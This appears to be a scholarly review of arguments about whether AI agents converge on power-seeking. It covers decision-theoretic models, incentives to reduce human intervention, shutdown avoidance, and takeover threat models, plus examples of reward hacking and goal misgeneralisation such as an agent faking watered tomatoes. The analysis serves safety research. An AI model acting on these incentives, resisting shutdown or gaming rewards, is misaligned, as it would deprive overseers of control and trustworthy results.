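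This lean is limited, because in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen (25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four). An act comes close to this minimum when its consequences are so uncertain that its expected utility is almost certain to be average. It is then the best act only if the other *n* − 1 acts are all below average, and each has an even chance of that.

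Gallow sees no reason to think that this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind can't be sure what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance than doing nothing. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may also make the future less predictable than switching it off. Getting rid of people might make the world easier to predict, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how they fought back. Even if the bias makes a choice more likely, that choice can still be very unlikely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

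### Choosing now and again later

The benefit of gathering resources usually comes later, when the agent uses them, so one-off choices leave out much of the reason to gather them. Gallow therefore turns to sequences of choices and considers two accounts of how a rational agent makes them. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and chooses its next step based on that. The two can behave differently in puzzles where, for example, somebody has predicted the agent's later choice and already rewarded the agent for it. Under both accounts, agents with random goals lean towards choices that give them more choices later.

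His example is a game called "Take or Wait?". Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent knows what they all are, and it has to take the last one if it has turned down the rest. It should take the first prize only if it likes that prize more than any of the other nine. If how much it likes each prize is drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, so it waits on the first day 9 times in 10. With a hundred prizes, it would wait 99 times in 100.

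The tendency to wait weakens as the prizes run out. An agent that has waited once takes the second prize with a probability of 1 in 9, and one that has reached the ninth day is equally likely to take that day's prize or wait for the last. Agents in this game wait because the prize they want is probably in the larger group still to come, not because they have a general preference for keeping their options open.

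Such agents don't necessarily try to stay alive, even though a dead agent has no more choices. Gallow shows this with a version of Russian roulette. An agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round that has a 1 in 6 chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. He finds that a resolute agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to stay safe, because playing opens up further choices and the safe option doesn't.

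The effect appears with as few as two rounds. In a one-round game, half of all random agents will pull the trigger, because any two acts are equally likely to be preferred and these agents are as likely to want to be dead as alive. If survivors can choose to play a second round, there are three plans: stay safe, play once, or play twice. With normally distributed desires, staying safe is best for only about 36 per cent of agents, so about 64 per cent pull the trigger at least once.

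The example separates having more choices from surviving, but it relies on a game in which caution ends all further choice. Outside such games, staying alive usually leaves more options open. If being switched off led to one possible future and staying on let the agent pick from nine others, the prize arithmetic would apply and 9 random agents in 10 would stay on. Gallow accepts that the lean towards more choices can coincide with survival in particular decisions, but argues that this has to be shown. He is equally cautious about whether the lean would lead an agent to eliminate humanity. People might threaten its future choices, but other thinking beings also force an agent to make decisions, so a world without them could offer it fewer choices.

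He also finds that agents with random goals lean towards keeping the desires they already have, which matches an entry on Bostrom's list. He finds no lean towards the other entries, and concludes that the convergence thesis has "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. He thinks the leans he found do not show that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine, and that finding out how dangerous such machines are will take empirical work on what they want, if they want anything. Tarsney describes this case against convergence as mainly negative, because it is meant to show that the thesis has too little support, not to refute it.

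### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow posted a 2023 draft of the paper on the forum LessWrong, where one reader objected that it tested the wrong thing. The reader wrote that the point of acquiring technology or resources is to be in a better position later, and that none of the acts in the draft had a similar effect.

The reader proposed a world that an agent can edit over a million time steps. The agent can make a small edit at every step, or spend the first step improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger edits. Gallow's result implies that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of these complete plans. The reader accepted this but thought it beside the point, because the convergence thesis is about whether most of the *best* plans begin with improving technology. That could be true even if a random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair of complete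 plans.

A smaller example shows that both can be true at once. Suppose an agent can walk to any of 10 destinations, or first build a boat and then reach any of 90 others. Each of its 100 complete plans leads with certainty to a different destination, and how much it likes each destination is drawn independently from the same distribution.

- Take any walking plan and any boat plan. The agent has a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one.
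- Each of the 100 plans has a 1 per cent chance of being the best.
- The best plan begins with building a boat 90 per cent of the time.

No single plan can have more than a 50 per cent chance of being best, but a first step can, because many plans share it. An observer could have no better than a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the agent's final destination, yet be right 9 times out of 10 about whether to sell it timber.

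This is consistent with what Gallow proved. His own prize game works the same way, and the bias he found towards having more choices later is the same effect. But it weakens his wider conclusion. If technology, resources and intelligence usually increase the number of things an agent can bring about, that bias should extend to them too, and Gallow has not shown that they don't increase that number.

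Gallow replied in the thread that two tendencies work in opposite directions. More plans begin with gaining power, which favours that first step, but those plans may also be less predictable, which counts against each of them. He had no idea which tendency would be stronger in the reader's example.

In the boat example, either can decide what the agent does. Suppose that each walking plan still leads to one destination for certain, but the sea is so rough that each boat plan could end at any of 100 places with equal probability, and no two boat plans share a possible destination. The magnitude for each boat plan falls from 1 to 0.1, so all 90 have expected utilities close to the average. The agent will walk if it likes at least one of the 10 nearby destinations clearly more than average, which it almost always does. With normally distributed desires, the share of agents that build a boat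 falls from 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

The reader suggested removing this effect by making the world fully predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. That would remove the lean towards certainty, but it could also remove the lean towards technology. If both first steps lead to equally many complete histories, and how much the agent likes each history is drawn independently from the same distribution, each step is equally likely to begin the best plan. Better technology helps only if the larger edits produce outcomes that differ more in ways the agent cares about. The reader acknowledged that the result would depend on the chosen distribution of desires.

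### Whether independent desires are a fair model of ignorance

Several readers of the draft thought the model's mistake was its independence condition. They argued that an agent that likes one world will probably like a very similar world almost as much.

If an agent's value for each possible world is drawn independently, the draws almost never produce the goals that either side uses as examples. Moving one leaf on one tree might change how much the agent values a world as much as destroying the Earth would. Hardly any desires that we would recognise as goals are like this. An agent that wants paperclips gives similar values to all worlds with the same number of paperclips, wherever the leaves are. Suppose we take twenty worlds, ten with plenty of paperclips and ten with none, and toss a coin for each to decide whether the agent rates it high or low. The chance that it rates all the paperclip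 worlds high and all the others low is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An agent that only wants to fetch a quart of milk would be similarly rare if we divided the worlds by whether the milk arrived.

The rough sea deterred agents from building a boat only when the values of the landing places were independent, so that agents cared intensely about exactly where they landed. Suppose instead that the 100 places where a boat might land are much alike to the agent, with a correlation of 0.9 between their values, while different plans still lead to unrelated places. Averaging over the 100 places then cancels out very little, so the magnitude no longer measures the spread of a boat plan's expected utility. That spread rises back to about 95 per cent of a walking plan's, and about 87 per cent of agents build a boat.

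But similarity between outcomes can also weaken convergence. If the 90 places that a boat could reach in calm water were 10 kinds of place with 9 nearly identical examples of each, the boat would offer little more variety than walking, and only slightly more than half of the agents would build one. The strength of convergence therefore depends on how many outcomes an agent would see as importantly different, which depends on its goals.

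Tarsney models ignorance with a different kind of symmetry. His distribution must stay the same if any two outcomes swap utilities, and it can't exclude any assignment of utilities in advance. Some results still hold. If there are no ties, the first of ten prizes still has a 1 in 10 chance of being the agent's favourite, even if liking one prize makes the agent more likely to like the rest. But when all outcomes are interchangeable, none can resemble one outcome more than another, so Tarsney's condition doesn't allow for the leaf either.

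Grand worlds complicate this further because they include the agent's own acts, so random desires cover those acts too. Some agents will dislike the act of building boats as strongly as others like a destination, and may walk for that reason. Ruling out such desires would assume something about an agent whose desires are supposed to be unknown. People do have them, as Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows.

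In the thread, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural he could find and a charitable reading of the thesis, and asked his critics which they would use instead. Arbital's entry on convergence had suggested counting goals that short computer programs can describe, which would make goals about paperclips and digits of pi far more common than desires about individual leaves. Another reader thought any such choice was arbitrary and the only distribution worth using was the one real training produces.

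That reader seems right about prediction. The prize game shows that rationality alone can push agents in some direction, even if we know nothing about their goals. But the strength of the push, and sometimes its direction, depends on assumptions about which outcomes an agent would treat as alike. Those assumptions have to come from knowing something about the agent's goals or how it acquired them.

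### An incentive without a distribution over goals

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid choosing a distribution over goals. He argues that people's power to stop or redirect an AI lowers its chances of achieving any goal that meets certain conditions. If this holds for each such goal separately, it makes no difference how common each one is.

The argument starts from goals that need the agent to keep running, with the same objective, for some time. Let *X* be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, *v* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the average loss when that happens. The agent expects to achieve *X* − *vL*. If *X* is 100, *L* is 60 and *v* is 20 per cent, it expects to achieve 88. If it could reduce *v* to 10 per cent and nothing else changed, it would expect to achieve 94. Making people less likely to intervene is therefore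 worth 6 points to the agent, whether the points stand for paperclips, digits of pi or games of chess.

Clark's claim depends heavily on its conditions. He excludes goals that can't be achieved without people's continued existence and welfare, and goals that the agent could hand over to something else before it stops running. The agent's objective also has to be *settled*, meaning that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected, either as information about what it should want or as a way of catching its mistakes. Suppose that half of all interventions lower an agent's score by 60 points and the other half prevent errors that would have lowered it by 80. The agent then gains an average of 10 points per intervention, so it does better with more oversight. Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic" once its conditions are met, but accepts that people dispute how many AI systems would have settled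 goals.

This answers part of Gallow's case. Some of his random agents would welcome being switched off, and they balance out those that would resist. Clark considers only agents for which an interruption is a loss, and those agents certainly have an incentive to avoid it. But predicting what an unknown AI will do still requires knowing how likely it is to be one of those agents, which depends on the distribution of goals.

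The size of the incentive is also unsettled, and Clark concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction". An agent that wants people to intervene less could try to remove them, but it could also influence them, make itself indispensable or comply, and the argument doesn't show which it would choose. If halving the chance of an intervention gains the agent 6 points but every way of doing so loses it at least 7, the agent will leave its overseers alone.

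## Whether most goals favour power

Gallow found only a few weak tendencies among agents whose goals could be anything. Other researchers have built models in which agents with very different goals converge on resources, survival or power. Their results depend on what an agent can do in the model and on how the researchers count goals.

### Taking resources from people the agent ignores

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) ask whether a powerful agent with no interest in people would leave them alone. They divide the universe into regions, one of which contains humanity. In each region, the agent can spend resources and take actions, which change the region and may produce more resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up these values and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to what happens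 in the human region if it assigns the same value to every possible state of that region.

An agent that is indifferent to the human region still has a reason to act there if it can get resources by doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that replaces the resources it uses and produces extra, as building solar panels does. They prove that if the extra resources would let the agent do better in the other regions, every optimal plan takes some of them. The same is true of an agent that cares about the human region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. Suppose the best and worst states of the human region differ by 5 points for the agent. It will take resources from that region if they would raise its score elsewhere from 100 to 108, but it might not if they would raise it only to 103.

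Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a toy example in which the universe consists of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit for energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns almost every bit in a region it doesn't care about. If it cares about the region, it turns some of the bits there into 1s and burns the rest, which is no better for inhabitants who wanted a different pattern. They conclude that a powerful agent would trade with people only while trading brought in more than taking their resources.

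The result therefore depends on whether an agent gains more than it loses by taking resources, which the model leaves open. The model doesn't separately represent people who fight back, so their resistance would appear only as a smaller net gain for the agent. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects that the result is about how an agent trades off its values. An agent that cares enough about the other regions will sacrifice the human one, but that doesn't tell us whether AI systems would have such values.

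### Counting goals by swapping rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask more generally which actions are best under most goals. They use a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number.

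The agent collects a reward at every step but gives less weight to later ones. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is a discount rate between 0 and 1. For example, a reward of 8 that is three steps away is worth 1 now if *γ* is 0.5, and about 7.8 if *γ* is 0.99. As *γ* approaches 1, the rewards the agent collects on the way to its final situation stop mattering, and only its average reward over an endless future counts.

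Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, across many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there if it acted perfectly. In symbols, the power of state *s* is

(1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total of discounted rewards that the agent can get from *s* onwards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

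Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so that state has a power of 1/2. A patient agent that can choose between two states to stay in forever will choose the better one, whose reward is 2/3 on average, so the agent's position has a power of 2/3. With three such states to choose from, the power is 3/4.

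More power in this sense is not always worth having. Turner and colleagues describe a junction where one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and the other to a position with a power of 2/3. From the first position, the agent can reach three permanent endings, including the two it can reach from the second. But the first move is best for only a third of goals. For the other two-thirds, the agent can reach its favourite ending sooner through the second position.

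There are infinitely many possible goals, so Turner and colleagues need a way to define what is best for "most" of them. They take a reward function and consider every way of swapping its rewards between states. They say one action tends to be better than another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these arrangements favour it as favour the other. This definition requires no assumption about how common large and small rewards are, but it counts every arrangement of the same rewards equally.

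Suppose a patient agent has to choose between being shut down and three other permanent endings. Its rewards for the four endings are 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, each representing a different goal, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. The other 18, or three in four, favour avoiding shutdown. Any four different numbers would give the same result. The arithmetic is the same as in Gallow's prize game, but here the rewards don't have to be independent of one another.

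The agent's patience matters. Suppose it has to walk down a corridor before it can choose *A*, *B* or *C*. A very impatient agent compares only the next two states, shutdown and the corridor. Half the possible arrangements give shutdown the higher reward, so half of these agents would choose it.

The original theorem guarantees only that arrangements favouring shutdown are not in the majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a stronger result that gives the three-to-one ratio in this example. For every arrangement that favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of *A*, *B* or *C* gives three different arrangements that favour staying on.

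Turner and Tadepalli also dropped the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice. The agent only has to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that swapping its settings can redirect it from shutdown to the other outcomes. A system that shuts itself down under every setting is not retargetable. They give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game. An older learning method called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards cannot send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a method that searches the game much more thoroughly, probably can be redirected. They speculate that more capable training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and so will tend to produce agents that seek power.

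Whether most goals favour power also depends on whether the agent chooses between moves or between later outcomes. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five moves at the start. If every move except "down" were fatal, an agent that preferred some moves to others would usually die, because four of the five would kill it. An agent that chose between later outcomes would usually go down, because many more outcomes would be available to it if it lived.

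### The Dreamland objection

Thorstad argues that this way of counting goals proves too much. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The agent does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

The objection also works if shutdown remains possible. Suppose we keep it in the earlier example and add a Dreamland with twelve permanent endings, so that the agent now has 16. One of the dreams has the highest reward in 12 out of every 16 arrangements, *A*, *B* or *C* has it in three, and shutdown has it in one. Three-quarters of goals now favour Dreamland. The reasoning that led us to expect most agents to avoid shutdown should therefore lead us to expect most of them to choose Dreamland.

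Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the threat would be easy to remove. Engineers could tell their AI systems about Dreamland and make it as large as they liked. With 396 dreams, 99 per cent of goals would favour it. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would realise that the dreams are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it means giving up the counting argument. If twelve similar dreams should count as roughly one ending, we can't conclude much from counting one shutdown state and three alternatives.

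The first reply is less damaging than it looks, because Dreamland is harmless only by Thorstad's stipulation that nothing in it affects the outside world. A real machine whose goal was to count sheep forever would need electricity and working hardware, and it would have a reason to protect both. To make a real Dreamland harmless, engineers would have to ensure that agents could neither leave nor lose it, or that they didn't care about losing it.

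The second problem is harder to avoid. It also arose when 90 landing places turned out to be ten kinds of place with nine near-copies of each. Defenders could reply that *A*, *B* and *C* differ in ways that matter to most agents, whereas the dreams do not. That may be true, but it relies on a claim about what agents are likely to care about, and swapping rewards between states was supposed to make such claims unnecessary. Thorstad also objects that the swapped goals may have been harder for an agent to acquire than its own. Whether they were depends on how training works.

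### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that even if most goals favour avoiding shutdown, this is not yet a reason to expect agents to disempower humanity. Resistance to being switched off would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but it wouldn't explain why the AI was trying to do so.

Turner and colleagues write that patient agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, and conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. But they have not proved this conjecture, and they say they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

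Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that agents need resources to keep their options open and must stop people from closing those options off. He replies that getting rid of people could also remove options, as Gallow pointed out, and that an agent can value its options without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them. The second is that agents will seek power itself. But in this model, power only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

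Even an agent that prefers to stay on may not resist being shut down. Losing reward temporarily would not deter a perfectly patient agent, because only its final situation counts. Suppose shutdown is worth 6 per step forever and *A* is worth 6.01. The agent would go through a thousand steps with no reward to reach *A*. But if resisting had a 10 per cent chance of leaving it permanently in a state worth 0, resisting would be worth only 0.9 × 6.01, or about 5.4, and the agent would accept shutdown.

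The theorems allow for some chance events, but only if the larger set of possibilities contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes this condition hard to meet. The theorems also assume that the agent can see the full state of the world, which real systems rarely can.

Thorstad also makes a broader objection, which he calls the "wise fool problem". He argues that the models are about agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but represent them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that can't even account for human thought. This seems less serious than his other objections, because the theorems concern only what an optimal agent chooses, however complicated its reasoning. A more important restriction is that the agent's goals have to take the form of rewards for being in particular states.

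### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that didn't depend on this kind of goal or on a particular kind of environment. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a list of the probabilities of all the outcomes. The agent has more power at a point in the tree when it can choose from a wider set of lotteries there.

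Tarsney assumes that goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any assignment of utilities. He gives zero probability to agents that value every outcome equally, since they have no goals in any useful sense. He then distinguishes three grades of convergence for an agent choosing between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power.

- Convergence is *weak* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other one.
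- It is *strict* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- It is *absolute* if the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with a probability of 1.

Each has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions, so strict convergence could still mean a probability of only 50.1 per cent.

Tarsney gives four definitions of what it means for one position to offer more power than another, and works out which grade each achieves.

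- **Inclusion.** The more powerful position offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. This gives strict convergence. If one position lets an agent choose *A* or *B* and another lets it choose *A*, *B* or *C*, an agent whose favourite is *C* will take the second. The others don't mind which they take. If they toss a coin, two-thirds of random agents end up in the more powerful position.
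- **Interiority.** The more powerful position extends the range of lotteries in every direction. This gives absolute convergence. Suppose that one position lets an agent give any one of three outcomes a 40 per cent chance, with 30 per cent for each of the others. A second lets it give any one outcome 60 per cent, with 20 per cent for each of the others. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent prefers the second, because it can make its favourite outcome more likely.
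- **Permuted inclusion.** The more powerful position offers every lottery that the other does, and more, once we swap some of the outcomes' labels. This guarantees only weak convergence.
- **Permuted interiority.** The more powerful position extends the other's range in every direction, again after some labels have changed places. This gives strict but not absolute convergence.

The third definition falls short because the extra lotteries may be useless. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first of these into the lottery from going up, so going down offers strictly more. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and an agent with the opposite preference will go down. The two preferences are equally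 likely, so going down is no more likely than going up.

The fourth definition avoids this because the extra lotteries help every agent a little. Suppose the first of two positions gives outcome 1 an 80 per cent chance and the other two outcomes 10 per cent each. The second gives outcome 2 an 80 per cent chance and the others 10 per cent each, but also lets the agent move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. Agents that strongly prefer outcome 1 still take the first position, and an equal number that strongly prefer outcome 2 take the second. Agents that like outcomes 1 and 2 about equally take the second because of the extra five points, so more agents choose the second position than the first.

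These results support some of the means on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can't act, so it has only one lottery. A surviving agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have others to choose from. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may extend the agent's range in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

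The first two definitions also avoid the Dreamland objection. They require one position to offer the same lotteries as the other, so offering many different ones doesn't count. An agent that can stay on or switch itself off has more power than one that is already off, no matter how many states are added to Dreamland. Dreamland outranks *A*, *B* and *C* under the third definition, which allows one outcome to stand in for another, but not under the fourth, because nothing can extend an agent's range beyond making an outcome certain.

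Any agent with a goal would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power that extends its range in every direction. With mere inclusion, only some agents would accept a risk. But Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely fit either definition, because almost every action closes off something that another would have left open.

Tarsney's agents care only about outcomes, but an agent could also dislike the act of seeking power, whatever the outcome. Such a dislike could be arbitrarily strong, so allowing for it would rule out absolute convergence. He thinks the weaker grades of convergence might still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it.

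### Why power has no complete ranking

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose under every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. This rules out a single power score that works for all those distributions, which would be more useful than definitions that leave many pairs of positions unranked.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two abilities. It can *remove* one outcome, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Or it can *boost* one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

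An easily pleased agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so it prefers to remove. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Removing a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/3, while boosting its favourite gives 1/2, so it prefers to boost.

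| | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Not knowing which outcomes an agent likes doesn't help settle which ability it would choose. We could be almost sure that an agent was easily pleased and have no idea which outcome it hated. Tarsney's conditions don't let us rule out every other kind of goal, but we can make the others as unlikely as we want. Some permitted distributions therefore make an agent almost certain to remove an outcome, while others make it almost certain to boost one. A complete ranking would have to put one ability above the other or call them equal, and any of these rankings would be wrong for some permitted distributions.

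One reasonable measure of power is the agent's average ability to bring things about. For every possible set of outcomes, we find the highest probability that the agent could give to that set, and then we average these probabilities. In this example, both abilities score exactly 31/48, or about 0.65, even though nearly all easily pleased agents would choose one and nearly all hard-to-please agents would choose the other.

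Turner and colleagues give each state a single number for its power, but that number depends on the distribution of goals they choose. If the only possible goal were to be shut down, shutdown would have the most power of any state. Their theorems deal with this by comparing versions of each distribution with the utilities swapped between outcomes. Tarsney's example shows that this isn't always enough, because swapping changes which outcome an agent hates but never turns an agent with one bad outcome into an agent with three.

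### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney thinks the missing rankings matter less if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can choose any lottery, including every lottery it could have had in any other position. It doesn't have to choose between removing bad outcomes and boosting good ones, so easily pleased and hard-to-please agents have no reason to disagree.

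An agent is unlikely to get absolute power, but nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent faces a 25 per cent chance of each of the four outcomes. It could gain the power to give any one outcome it chooses a 97 per cent chance, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. This would raise the easily pleased agent's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.99, and the hard-to-please agent's from 0.25 to 0.97.

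Both agents would take large risks for this. If failure led to an outcome worth 0, the easily pleased agent would still try if the chance of failure was below about 24 per cent, and the hard-to-please agent would try if it was below about 74 per cent. But if the easily pleased agent could already remove the outcome it hated, its expected utility would be 1 and it would have nothing to gain. Tarsney also excludes agents whose prospects are already very good and cases in which seeking power has large downsides. His result therefore fits Carlsmith's account, in which an AI that could easily take over would still compare the takeover with its best alternative.

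In a world with many rivals, there is no such prize. Tarsney has in mind something like the present human world, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power. Seeking more is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Gaining one kind of power often means losing some of another, and knowing that power is a convergent goal may tell us little about what an agent will do.

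That doesn't necessarily make a world with many powerful AI systems safe. Cappelen and colleagues consider a simple model in which it would be safer than a world with only one. Suppose any superintelligent AI has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned with people. If there is only one, people have a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, about 30 per cent will be aligned and get about 30 per cent of the resources, which could be enough for people to survive. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, that the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity anyway, and that the aligned ones might be less capable.

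Even absolute power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them can therefore get any pizza they like, so they all have absolute power over the order at once.

This works only because everyone would give way. If two of the friends wanted different toppings and neither would back down, each could be sure of getting their choice only if the other couldn't prevent it. The same would be true of people and an AI if the AI wanted to keep running and people insisted on being able to switch it off. Tarsney thinks it's plausible that agents who want different things and won't defer to each other have to compete for power to some extent. He doesn't settle when an agent seeking power would also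 have a reason to disempower others.

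## Which goals accidents in training produce

The theorems about power rely on counting goals, regardless of how an agent would come to have them. Real systems get their goals, if they have any, from training on particular tasks, so an accident disturbs a process that was already leading toward certain goals. Four kinds of accident disturb this process, each at a different point.

- **Reward misspecification.** The developers reward a measure that comes apart from what they wanted. Training works as designed but aims at the wrong thing.
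- **A coding fault.** The developers choose a sensible reward, but a mistake in the software makes training apply a different one.
- **Goal misgeneralisation.** The reward is right, but the system learns another goal that happens to fit the training situations.
- **A fault after training.** The developers change the system's instructions, settings or surrounding software, and it starts to behave differently.

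### One case of each

The standard example of reward misspecification comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), which describes a small simulated garden where an agent had to water tomatoes by walking over them. Each tomato had a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent earned reward for the number of tomatoes that *looked* watered, and stepping onto one particular square put a bucket over its head that made them all look watered. Agents trained with two different learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

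*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a coding fault at OpenAI that occurred while researchers were training a language model to continue text in ways that people rated highly. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people rated worst. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language. As a result, the model was optimised for low ratings but still wrote fluently. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

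In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up every key. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and the detours delayed its reward.

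The fourth case dates from April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She concluded that it had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early, avoiding responsibility and choosing the quickest action over the best one. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later traced the problem to several programming faults, one of which came from a change meant to shorten the model's answers.

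Laziness can have other causes. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders had taught models to write at length because long answers looked thorough, and that developers then overcorrected to save money. In that case, both the wordiness and the laziness would be results of reward misspecification. A user who sees only the finished product can't easily tell which kind of accident caused a fault.

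The first three cases are old. The tomato agents used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the key collector played a simple arcade game. These cases are poor evidence of how often current systems go wrong, but better evidence of which goals a system learns when its training does go wrong.

### Accidents land near the training

The goals these accidents produced all involved tomatoes, ratings or keys, which there would be no reason to expect if the accidents had drawn goals at random from everything an agent could want. The tomato agents learned to produce the appearance of the intended result, and the key collector pursued something it had needed to earn its reward. The reversed sign had the most extreme effect, but even that model aimed for the exact opposite of the intended goal rather than something unrelated. Gallow's proof about random desires pairs every set of desires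 with its mirror image, whereas OpenAI's bug produced the mirror image of one particular goal.

Separate training runs also tend to produce the same accidental goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, and they did so consistently across training runs with different random starting settings. In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape.

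Langosco and colleagues expect a substitute goal to correlate with the intended one during training and to be easier to learn, perhaps because it is simpler or is rewarded more often. In CoinRun, "go right" meets both conditions. A goal such as "go right unless there are exactly three enemies" would fit the training levels equally well if none of them had exactly three enemies, but nothing in training favours it.

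Language models show a similar pattern. Developers often train them with a *reward model*, a second model that stands in for human judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined how much these reward models rely on superficial features such as length. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models had learned to favor padding that can be mistaken for quality, rather than arbitrary features.

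A preference for harmful answers learned in one field can also spread to very different fields. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field. One, trained on medical pairs, came to prefer the harmful answer in 99 per cent of medical tests, 97 per cent of legal tests, 83 per cent of financial tests and all tests about safety in the home, but only 55 per cent of tests about relationships. Language models trained on the same pairs changed much less, and none of those built on one of the two base models came to favour the harmful answers overall.

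Faulty AI systems mostly err in the same direction, because the same training shaped their goals. This weakens the natural objection to convergence, which assumes that their goals would scatter like the needles of badly made compasses. But it doesn't establish that AI systems will seek power. If accidental goals resemble the trained ones, what matters is whether those goals favour power.

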